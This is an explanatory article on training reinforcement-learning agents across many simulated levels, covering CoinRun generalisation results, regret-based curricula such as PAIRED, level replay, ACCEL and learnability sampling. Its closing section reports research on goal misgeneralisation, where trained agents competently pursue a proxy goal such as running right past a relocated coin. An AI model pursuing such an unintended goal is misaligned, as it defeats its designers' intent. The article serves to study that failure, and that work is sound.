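# Training agents across many simulated environments: curricula, scenario analysis and generalisation

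## What it means to train one agent on many simulations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its next action based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt, or episode, and the aim is a policy with a high average return.

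Most of this practice happens in simulation, because trial and error in the physical world is slow and breaks things. An environment is a simulated world with its own dynamics, observations and reward. It usually comes in many versions. For example, a maze program can generate millions of mazes, and a physics simulator can run with any friction the user sets. A level is one fully specified version, such as a single maze layout or a single setting of friction and mass. The level stays fixed during an episode and can change between episodes.

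An agent that trains across many levels learns one policy for all of them, and that policy must also work on levels not used in training. The simplest way to choose the training levels is domain randomisation, which draws them at random from a fixed distribution. A curriculum is a rule that changes how levels are chosen as training proceeds. In unsupervised environment design, a second program, the teacher, picks or builds levels based on the agent's performance.

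### CoinRun and the number of levels

For most of the 2010s, researchers trained and tested their agents on the same games, often old Atari titles, so a high score could come from skill or from memory. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game built to distinguish the two. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, avoiding fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. Only the coin brings a reward. A generator builds each level from a seed, a number that determines the whole layout, so the researchers could make as many levels as they liked and know exactly which ones an agent had played.

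The team trained nine agents that differed only in the number of levels they practised on. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and each episode used one level picked from the set with equal probability. The ninth got a new level every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The team then tested each agent on its training levels and, with no further training (zero-shot), on held-out levels reserved for testing. They ran the whole experiment five times, with newly generated training sets, on each of two networks, one with three convolutional layers and one deeper.

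| Training levels | Three-layer network: training / new levels | Gap | Deeper network: training / new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% / 66.8% | 32.7 | 99.4% / 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7% / 72.5% | 23.2 | 97.7% / 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2% / 78.4% | 11.8 | 97.7% / 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2% / 87.6% | 1.7 | 98.0% / 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9% / 90.0% | 0.8 | 98.1% / 98.3% | −0.2 |

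*Share of CoinRun levels solved, from Cobbe and colleagues; gaps in percentage points.*

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all the levels they had trained on but only two thirds of new ones. This gap shrank as the training sets grew, and the deeper network had almost closed it at 4,000 levels. The three-layer network's gap fell by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 levels, but about 10 of those points came from a lower score on the training levels, presumably because it could no longer memorise so many. Even an agent that acts at random has no gap, so Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, advise readers to look at the test score first and to use the gap as a supplement.

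The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze task from the CoinRun study, where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, training on 16,000 mazes still left a gap of 12 points, and closing that gap took 128,000 mazes. Most of the same team then built Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

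The researchers also tried the older practice of training on a fixed sequence of levels. The agent always began on the same level, moved on to the next when it finished, and went back to the start when it failed. Agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

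These results are from small networks in 2019, but later researchers have taken the lesson as a premise. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Liu and David (2026) start from the observation that an agent trained in one fixed environment tends to memorise that environment's details, and they build software to generate variants automatically.

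### Two kinds of unseen condition

Every new level in CoinRun came from the same generator as the training levels. An agent faces a harder test when it meets conditions that its generator never produces. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a physics simulator in which training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A level with friction of 0.7 and gravity of 1 is then new but within the training range, while one with friction of 1.1 and gravity of 1.5 is outside it.

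The agent has trained with friction at 0.5 and with gravity at 0.5, but never with both at once. The survey calls testing on this pair "combinatorial interpolation", and notes that the test is much harder for an agent that never saw the two quantities vary together than for one that did. A range in several dimensions therefore has gaps inside it, which a list of the lowest and highest values will not show.

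An agent's score on a large random sample of new levels is a fair estimate of its score on further levels from the same generator, but however large the sample, it doesn't show how the agent will perform under conditions outside the generator's range, such as stronger gravity. The most common practical case of leaving that range is the move from simulation to a physical machine. Performance usually drops, and engineers call this loss the sim-to-real gap. Domain randomisation varies the simulated conditions widely in the hope that the real ones will fall inside the range, or close to it.

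Training on many levels doesn't guarantee that an agent will generalise outside their range. It is easy to construct an environment in which the training levels contain no information about the test levels, so any claim of such generalisation rests on an assumption about what the two have in common. One such assumption is smoothness. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes a method for agents with very few training levels. It approximates how the dynamics and reward would change if a level's parameters changed slightly, and uses the approximation to generate practice data for neighbouring levels that nobody simulated. The method helps where small changes in the parameters have small and regular effects, a condition that fails when, for example, a road freezes at zero degrees.

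### Three objectives

A single policy is rarely optimal on every level, so a designer has to decide what counts as doing well overall. U(π, θ) is the average return of policy π on level θ, and p(θ) is the probability of meeting that level. Designers commonly use one of three objectives.

- Expected return: choose the π that maximises Σ p(θ) · U(π, θ), the average over levels.
- Worst-case return: choose the π that maximises the smallest value of U(π, θ) over all levels.
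- Minimax regret: choose the π that minimises the largest value of R(π, θ) over all levels, where R(π, θ) = U(best policy for θ, θ) − U(π, θ).

R is regret, the best return achievable on a level minus the return the policy gets there. The regret rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) cites his 1951 paper.

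A small example shows how much the objectives can differ. A road may be dry, icy or flooded, and a driver must decide what to do before finding out which. One driver goes fast, one drives carefully and one stays home.

| Road | Probability | Fast driver | Careful driver | Stays home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 10 (0) | 8 (2) | 1 (9) |
| Icy | 0.09 | 2 (5) | 7 (0) | 1 (6) |
| Flooded | 0.01 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 1 (0) |
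| Expected return | | **9.18** | 7.83 | 1.00 |
| Worst return | | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Largest regret | | 5 | **2** | 9 |

*Returns, with regrets in brackets; bold marks the winner under each objective.*

The fast driver has the higher expected return, because dry roads are so common that the 5 points lost on ice hardly matter. Plain domain randomisation maximises this expected return, with the designer's sampling frequencies in place of p. Its weaknesses are that a rare disaster can have little effect on the average, and that someone has to supply the probabilities.

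The worst-case rule needs no probabilities. It favours staying home because of the flood, a level on which no driver can score more than 1. Under this rule, a driver who gives up 9 points on a dry road to secure that 1 comes out ahead. In training, a teacher that looks for the agent's lowest returns has the same defect, since it drifts towards impossible levels.

Regret removes the defect because it measures only how far an agent falls short of the best achievable return. A driver's regret on the flooded road is at most 1, so that road no longer determines the choice, and the careful driver has the smallest maximum regret, 2. Beukman and colleagues give this as a main reason for training on high-regret levels, since levels that are too easy or impossible have little regret. Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return on each level, which is usually unknown, so practical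 methods rely on estimates.

Decision theorists have an older complaint that the rule's choice can depend on options nobody takes. Adding a reckless driver who earns 16 on a dry road and nothing otherwise raises the best achievable return on a dry road to 16. The careful driver's largest regret rises to 8 and the fast driver's to 6, while the reckless driver's is 7. The rule now selects the fast driver, although nothing about the fast or the careful driver has changed. For a learning agent, the options are all the policies its network could represent, so the complaint matters less than it does for a committee with a short list. But an error in the estimate of the best achievable return can still change which policy looks safest.

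If the driver could see the road's condition in time, the same policy would be best under all three objectives. It would drive fast when the road is dry, drive carefully when it is icy, and stay home in a flood, with no regret on any level. The objectives conflict only when levels that require different behaviour look the same to the agent, or when the agent lacks the capacity to learn them all.

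People who plan reservoirs or power grids face a table of the same shape. A water agency cannot know the next fifty years of rainfall and demand, so its analysts write down many possible courses of outside conditions, called scenarios or futures, and simulate a plan against each one to see where it fails. This is called scenario analysis. A future corresponds to a level, and a plan to a policy. The analysts usually start with a plan that people drew up, whereas reinforcement learning revises the policy after each batch of episodes. Planners are also often unwilling to assign probabilities to futures. Without probabilities they cannot calculate expected return, so they use worst-case or regret rules instead.

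### Breadth, order and weight

When an agent does better after training on many levels, the cause may be the variety of the levels, the order in which the agent trained on them, or the weight each one had in training. Most methods change all three at once, and reports of success often don't separate their effects.

Breadth describes which levels can occur in training. The CoinRun experiment isolated one aspect of it, the number of levels from a single generator, because every level in a set was equally likely throughout training. The experiment did not widen the range of conditions those levels could contain, and more levels can't teach an agent about a condition that is missing from all of them, such as ice in a set of 16,000 simulated roads.

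To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter has to hold the total exposure to each level constant and change only the timing. Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, did this for small language-model-style networks on 12 synthetic tasks. They ranked the examples by difficulty in 33 different ways, trained at three budgets, and compared an easy-to-hard curriculum with the same overall mixture in no particular order and with the curriculum reversed. On the hardest examples, easy-to-hard training gave better results than the unordered mixture, and it beat the reversed curriculum in 92 of 99 comparisons.

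However, the gain did not extend to easy examples, where the unordered mixture did better, and the overall averages were similar. No curriculum beat ordinary uniform sampling in every setting, and the effects were much weaker on real data with pretrained models. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025), which studied language models learning mathematics with a fixed budget and fixed data, also reports that order alone can change the outcome and that no single order is best.

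Neither experiment involved an agent acting in an environment, but *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) did. It cut the first level of the game into six segments and trained agents on them in different orders. In the original order, which opens on flat ground with a single enemy, agents won 94.7% of the time by the end of training, against an average of 89.0% for ten random orders. One random order did slightly better than the original, at 95.2%. All ten training runs in the original order learned reliably, while some runs in the reversed order and some in the random orders failed badly. These results show that order affects how quickly and reliably an agent learns. They don't show whether it affects performance on new levels, because the win rates were measured on the maps the agents trained on.

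A curriculum can do harm by changing the weight of each level, which is the share of practice that the level gets. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. A sensible curriculum shows the car a lot of ice because the car handles ice badly. The car may then learn to drive as if ice were common, and go very slowly even in fair weather.

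In the driver table, if floods stay at 1% and the share of icy roads in training rises above about 28%, the careful driver has the higher expected return. An agent trained with ice on half its roads would therefore learn to drive carefully, and on real roads it would average 7.83, compared with 9.18 for the fast driver. That may be acceptable to someone who wants minimax regret, but it is a mistake if the goal was expected return, and the training scores would not show this.

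The distortion arises only when the agent cannot tell which level it is on. If the car can see the ice, extra practice on ice improves its driving there without changing how it drives on dry roads. If it cannot, showing ice at its true frequency removes the distortion, but the car then gets little practice on ice and may never learn to handle it. SAMPLR, a method proposed by Jiang and colleagues, keeps the extra practice by letting the curriculum choose icy roads at any frequency. Before each update to the policy, it replaces what happened after each action with an outcome simulated under conditions that would be likely in reality, given what the car has observed so far. The car still encounters the situations that icy roads produce, but it learns from outcomes at their real frequencies.

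A policy that is optimal under this scheme is provably also optimal for the true frequencies, in every situation that training covers. The method needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, which most can. It also needs the true frequency of ice on the road, which someone has to estimate from weather records, whereas the equivalent number for a card game can be calculated from the rules.

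## Mazes in which a second program picks the training levels

Most research on unsupervised environment design uses small mazes. The standard maze is a square grid, usually 13 by 13 cells in training, with a start, a goal and blocks. The agent sees only a small patch of cells in front of it and earns a reward only if it reaches the goal. A level is one arrangement of the start, the goal and the blocks, so a teacher program that places them controls the whole level.

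A program that scatters blocks at random almost never makes a long, winding corridor, so an agent trained by domain randomisation mostly learns to cross rooms with a few obstacles. But researchers test it on held-out, hand-drawn mazes, many of which are full of corridors.

### PAIRED: a level builder and two agents

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). PAIRED trains three networks together. The teacher builds the mazes, the protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same mazes for comparison. Each round of training has four steps.

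1. The teacher places the start, then the goal, and then the blocks one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at the maze.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The program adjusts the protagonist to make this number smaller, and the teacher and the antagonist to make it larger.

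The teacher is rewarded for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. It gets no reward for an impossible maze, where both agents score zero, or for one that both solve equally well. If faster solutions score higher, the teacher's reward is highest for the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve. Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes, and the antagonist scores 0.9 on the shorter one and 0.5 on the longer one. The shorter maze has the larger regret, so the teacher learns to build mazes like it until the protagonist can solve them. Longer mazes then have the larger regret, so the teacher moves on to those and the difficulty rises.

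Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a worst-case teacher, which is rewarded more when the agent scores less. They trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at every test maze. The methods performed similarly in rooms with scattered blocks, except that agents trained by the worst-case teacher did worse when there were 50 blocks. On two hard hand-drawn mazes, Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained by the worst-case teacher succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels never reached the goal in either maze. Five agents per method is a small sample, but agents trained on random levels would be expected to fail in these mazes if random blocks rarely form corridors.

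### The equilibrium argument

Game theory also gives a reason to train on high-regret levels. A game is in Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In PAIRED, the teacher and the antagonist can count as a single opponent whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss. In such a two-player game, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimises the opponent's best possible score. The opponent's score is the protagonist's regret, so at equilibrium the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy.

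A second theorem guarantees that the minimax-regret policy solves every solvable level if some single policy can do so and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. The range of rewards for success and the range for failure must each be smaller than the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure.

The choice of rewards can affect which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose failure earns 0 and success earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. One policy solves both of two mazes but is so slow on the first that it earns 0.1 out of a possible 1, so its largest regret is 0.9. Another policy earns the full 1 on the first maze but fails the second, where the best possible return is 0.5. Its largest regret is 0.5, so it is the better policy under minimax regret, even though it fails a solvable maze. This could not happen if every success earned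 at least 0.6.

In practice, several of the argument's conditions fail:

- **Convergence.** Nobody has proved that training reaches an equilibrium. Networks that learn by small adjustments against one another may keep changing without settling.
- **A strong opponent.** The teacher and the antagonist must together be the best possible opponent. If they are merely each doing their best separately, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is worth little if the antagonist is poor.
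- **A policy that can do everything.** The promise that the agent solves every solvable level assumes that one policy can do so, and an agent with a partial view may lack the information it needs.
- **True regret.** The proofs are about regret itself, while the programs use estimates of it.

Even at equilibrium, the guarantee covers only the levels that the teacher is able to build.

### Replaying and editing levels

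PAIRED's teacher is hard to train because it makes dozens of choices before it gets a single score, and it adapts slowly while the agent keeps changing. Prioritised level replay doesn't use a trained teacher. A random generator proposes levels, and the program keeps those with the highest scores in a buffer. At the start of each episode, the program either replays a level from the buffer or draws a new one. In the original version, the agent learns from both.

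Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) extended the equilibrium argument to this method in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. The buffer acts as a teacher that maximises regret, and the random generator acts as a second teacher with no objective. If a share p of training comes from the buffer, the policy's largest regret at equilibrium is within 2B(1 − p) of the smallest achievable, where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the training uses replayed levels, this margin is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. With 95% replay, the margin falls to 0.1.

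The formula suggests, surprisingly, that the method would improve if the agent stopped learning from new levels. In robust prioritised level replay, the agent attempts each new level only so that the program can score it, and learns only from replayed levels. This reduces the margin to zero, although the agent discards much of its experience.

After 250 million training steps on mazes, the robust version beat both the original version and domain randomisation overall on the held-out mazes, with the same number of policy updates. Both versions of replay overtook PAIRED well before that point, even though the PAIRED agents had trained for 3 billion steps. The robust agent had learned to solve mazes by roughly following the right-hand wall, which also works in many mazes it had never seen.

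The same study included a car-racing game, where random levels did much better than in the mazes. The agents trained on generated tracks and then drove copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which the generator could not produce. Robust replay came first, but domain randomisation beat PAIRED, with or without replay. PAIRED's teacher had found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove badly even on simple tracks. Random tracks sometimes contain hairpin bends, and the game gives rewards all along the track, so an agent can learn a good deal without a teacher. In the mazes, the agent gets a reward only at the end, and random levels rarely contain the structure it needs to learn from.

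Replay can only select from levels the random generator produces. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which also builds on levels already found. ACCEL starts with empty rooms. The agent trains on a high-regret level from the buffer, and the program then makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding a block, removing one or moving the goal. The agent attempts the edited level without learning from it, and the program keeps the level if its estimated regret is high enough. Over many rounds, these edits turn the empty rooms into intricate mazes.

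The method assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little. This is often true in a maze, but adding a single block can seal the only corridor. ACCEL scores every edited level before using it, so a bad edit usually wastes only one attempt.

After 20,000 updates, or about 350 million steps, agents trained with ACCEL solved close to 100% of the held-out mazes, measured by the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results). Agents trained with robust replay, the next best method, solved less than 80%. Domain randomisation in this comparison placed between 0 and 60 blocks at random.

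### Estimating regret

In a plain grid maze, a program could use the shortest path to calculate the best achievable return, and therefore the agent's exact regret. In most tasks, finding that return would require training a separate agent to perfection on every level, which would take far more computation than the training it was meant to guide.

The replay methods instead estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. While it learns to act, the agent also learns a value function V, which predicts how much reward is still to come, based on what the agent has observed. Two such estimates are common.

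The first is positive value loss. At each step t, the program computes a surprise, δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t), where r(t) is the reward at that step and γ is a factor just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The surprise is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted. The estimate for an episode of T steps is

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δ(k)),

where λ sets how quickly later surprises lose weight. In words, it averages how much better than predicted the episode went from each step onwards, and counts anything worse than predicted as zero.

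The other is the maximum Monte Carlo estimate, or MaxMC. It takes the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, R_max, and subtracts the agent's average prediction:

MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ (R_max − V(t)).

Both can be badly wrong. If the agent has never reached the goal in a solvable maze and expects to fail, R_max and V are both about 0, so MaxMC is about 0, although the true regret may be close to 1. If the agent always solves a maze for a return of 0.9 but can't see the layout from where it stands, it may predict a return of only 0.6 on average. MaxMC is then 0.3, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn. The program would therefore replay the maze the agent has mastered instead of the one it can't solve.

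### Regret that no agent can remove

Regret can mislead a teacher even when it is measured perfectly. Beukman and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal hidden at the left or right end of the crossbar. The agent gets a reward of 1 for turning the correct way and −1 for turning the wrong way, but it can't see which way is correct. It can only guess, so its average return is 0. An agent that knew where the goal was would get 1, so the guessing agent's regret is 1, and training can't reduce it.

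If the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9, then even an agent that always fails them has a regret of at most 0.9. This is less than the unavoidable regret of 1 on T-mazes, so a teacher that always picks the level with the highest regret will keep choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. The agent still satisfies minimax regret, because no agent can get its maximum regret below 1.

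Beukman and colleagues showed this happening in several tasks, using exact regret. In one task, the agent chose among 64 levers, one of which gave a reward of 1 while the others gave −1. The teacher could reveal the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the rewards by ten. When the lever was hidden, guessing gave an average reward of about −9.7. The best possible reward was 10, so the regret was about 19.7. When the lever was revealed, regret could not exceed 2. Robust replay therefore trained the agent almost entirely with the correct lever hidden, and the agent did no better than guessing even when the lever was revealed.

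Their remedy, ReMiDi, runs the game in stages. Once the first stage has settled, ReMiDi fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that the highest-regret levels produce. It then starts a new teacher, which may choose only levels that the agent can tell apart from those. The agent keeps its minimax-regret guarantee while improving elsewhere. In the lever game, the agent chose correctly whenever the answer was visible. ReMiDi depends on working out which observation sequences each level can produce, which is easy in toy tasks but often impractical outside them.

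The researchers designed these tasks to show the problem. They say it had rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks because in most of them one policy could do well on every level, and because the usual estimates of regret are so inaccurate that teachers did not settle on the levels with the highest true regret.

### Sampling by learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined those estimates directly. They built JaxNav, a simulation of wheeled robots that steer around obstacles on an 11-by-11-metre map. Each robot senses its surroundings by laser and controls its speed and turning continuously, so the task is closer to real robotics than a grid maze. An early version of the paper reports that the leading regret-based methods either did no better than domain randomisation on JaxNav or needed a lot of tuning to beat it. When four robots shared a map, none of the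 methods beat it.

The tuning was slightly uneven. The team chose the basic learning settings to suit domain randomisation and reused them for every method, which may have helped the random baseline a little. But they used more runs to tune the settings specific to the regret-based methods (90 for replay and 270 for ACCEL) than to tune their own method (60).

To find out what had gone wrong, they compared each estimate of regret with the agent's success rate on 2,500 JaxNav levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. Both estimates tended to rise with success (the correlation was 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for positive value loss), although regret should be low on levels the agent has mastered. The team suspects that the value function is at fault, because a robot that sees little of the map is bad at predicting its own return.

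As an alternative to regret, they score each level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. The score is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0475 at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95, and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. They reason that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product is roughly the expected improvement.

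The Sampling for Learnability method draws several thousand random levels at regular intervals, runs the current agent on them without training it, and keeps the levels with the highest learnability scores. The agent then trains on these levels, in some settings mixed with random ones, until the next selection. The method doesn't train a level builder or edit levels, and its scoring doesn't use a value function.

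| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| Replay buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Learnability sampling, all random candidates | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| Learnability sampling, chosen levels | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

*What the level buffers held, averaged over training and three runs, from Rutherford and colleagues.*

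The regret-based buffers mostly held levels that the agent could already solve. Their average learnability was about the same as that of the random candidates, so scoring and storing levels gave the agent almost no benefit over random sampling.

The team also changed the test, because hand-drawn mazes are an arbitrary choice and an average over random mazes hides rare failures. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels and gave each agent ten attempts at every one. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst, for example the worst 1%, and used its average success in this second run as the score. They ran the levels again because an agent can do badly on a level in ten attempts through bad luck alone. Since each agent is tested on its own worst levels, a method can't score well just because its strengths happen to match a fixed list of test mazes.

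On JaxNav with a single robot, all methods scored about the same over the full 10,000 levels, but learnability sampling did clearly better on the worst ones. It also did better than the other methods with four robots and on XLand-Minigrid, a set of more varied grid tasks. On standard grid mazes, most methods scored about the same on the hand-drawn tests, and learnability sampling again did better on the worst levels.

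Learnability sampling's advantage over domain randomisation on grid mazes comes from a small share of the mazes. Rutherford and colleagues found that agents trained with both methods succeeded in at least about nine attempts out of ten on 9,610 of 10,000 mazes. Only learnability sampling reached that level on another 254, and only domain randomisation did on 33. When the team halved the maximum number of walls, the methods became almost indistinguishable. A curriculum therefore adds very little to average success on random mazes of this size, though it matters for the rare hard ones.

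The team also chose levels by a score close to true regret, 1 − p, admitting only levels they knew to be solvable. This matched learnability sampling on single-robot JaxNav, which suggests that training on high-regret levels is sound and that the problem lies in how regret is estimated. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the score did badly because impossible levels receive the maximum. In another experiment, the team gave equal weight to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always. This was worse than p(1 − p) but better than all the regret-based methods on both JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels that the agent has mastered or cannot solve.

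Learnability sampling needs many extra attempts, but these take little time when a graphics processor can simulate thousands of levels at once. On single-robot JaxNav, training with learnability sampling took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation and 84 for robust replay. The team gave their method fewer updates in these runs to make up for its extra attempts, but did not do so in the four-robot experiments, where a run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. In a slow simulator, the extra attempts could easily take too long to be worthwhile.

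The score also assumes that an attempt either succeeds or fails and that the simulation involves no chance. It has the T-maze problem too. An agent that guesses at random in those mazes succeeds half the time however long it trains, so the mazes would keep the highest possible learnability, 0.25.

### Better estimates and larger mazes

Since then, researchers have tried to improve the estimates of regret rather than abandon them. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) changes how ACCEL scores levels. It trains an extra network to predict the agent's next observation, and adds that network's error to positive value loss. The idea is that an agent may fall short because it misunderstands how the level works, which its errors about reward alone might not reveal. *TRACED* also gives a level a bonus if the estimated regret on other levels falls after the agent trains on it, as a sign that practice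 on that level helps with the others.

After 10,000 updates, agents trained with TRACED solved an average of 70% of their attempts at 12 held-out mazes, including every attempt at Labyrinth and 59% at Maze. The average was 60% without the prediction error and 50% without the bonus. Each figure comes from five runs, and the 60% has a standard error of 10 points, so the prediction error's contribution is uncertain.

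Cho and colleagues also tested the agents on much larger mazes without further training. On mazes of 51 by 51 cells, TRACED succeeded in 27% of attempts after 10,000 updates, and ACCEL in 20% after 20,000. On mazes of 100 by 100 cells, the rates were 10% and 12%. The reported margins of error range from 14 to 28 points, so neither difference is good evidence that one method is better. The agents could solve some mazes many times larger than those they trained on, but not reliably.

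The study also allows TRACED and domain randomisation to be compared over similar training times. Researchers usually compare methods after equal numbers of updates, which ignores the time spent finding and scoring levels. TRACED took 13.8 hours to complete 10,000 updates, while domain randomisation took 5.8 hours for 10,000 and 12.4 hours for 20,000. Even against domain randomisation with 20,000 updates, TRACED solved more of the 12 mazes, and far more of the 51-by-51 ones. Its advantage over random levels on mazes full of corridors therefore remained after allowing for the extra computing time.

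Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that positive value loss measures the wrong errors. It is high when the agent does better than predicted, whereas on a hard level one would expect the agent to do worse. Their estimate, maximised negative advantage, measures return that the agent could have earned but didn't. Suppose an agent comes within sight of the goal, where it predicts a return of 0.9, and then wanders off and earns nothing. If the prediction was right, a better policy could have earned at least 0.9 from there, so the loss is a lower bound on the agent's regret. The estimate averages such losses over the episode. Since the agent may be too optimistic about an impossible maze, the program scores any maze that the agent has never solved as zero.

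This estimate improved both replay and ACCEL on standard mazes of 13 by 13 cells. A more revealing test added a key and a locked door. In most random levels of this kind, the door isn't in the way, so the agent can ignore both. The agent has to fetch the key first in only a small fraction of random levels, but it had to do so in every test maze. Replay with either of the older estimates did extremely poorly, while replay with the new one did best among the methods that select or edit random levels.

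Learnability sampling also did poorly on the mazes with keys, which limits what we can conclude from its earlier success. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final result of an attempt carries too little information in these mazes. A 50% success rate could come from trouble with a long corridor or trouble with the key, and only practice on the key prepares the agent for the test.

The best results on these mazes came from training a teacher to build them, an approach that replay had seemed to make obsolete. In the method of Mead and colleagues, the teacher builds the maze while the agent explores it, filling in each part just before it comes into view. The teacher gets a score for each part, whereas PAIRED's teacher got one score for the whole maze, and it doesn't build parts that the agent never sees. On the standard mazes, a teacher trained to build each maze in full beforehand did so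 much worse than all the other methods that the researchers left it out of the tests with keys.

The builder's lead grew when the training mazes were enlarged to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 cells, although every method did worse than at 13 by 13. In a larger maze, a random generator is less likely to put the door where it blocks the way, so replay has fewer useful levels to find. But the methods were again compared by number of updates, and training with the builder takes about four times as long as training with replay or ACCEL. Mead and colleagues accept that replay may be the better choice on the small standard mazes, where all three methods had about the same final results.

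## Mazes in which an agent learns the wrong goal

An agent in new conditions may fail because it gets lost, or because it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in training the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. A mouse that heads for the corner then scores nearly as well as one that heads for the cheese, so training does little to favour one over the other. If the cheese is later somewhere else, the mouse that learned to head for the corner will still find its way there, but it will earn nothing.

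### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. One used CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the far right of every level, so getting the coin and running to the right earn the same reward. The team trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training on so many levels didn't prevent this because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

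An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin and used that as a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels, but that figure alone is weak evidence of what the agent was heading for.

They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, the smallest share they tried above zero, made the agents far less likely to miss the coin, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

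In another task, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent could not have learned from its training whether the designer cared about the colour or the shape.

In all these cases the reward was correct, and the agents scored badly on it in the new conditions. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a badly chosen reward, on which an agent can score well while doing something nobody wanted. To distinguish it from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing a goal or if it is following simple fixed rules. They tested this on scripted paths in a small grid. The estimated probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for paths that led to the goal's old position, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random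 until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Two theorems about rare levels

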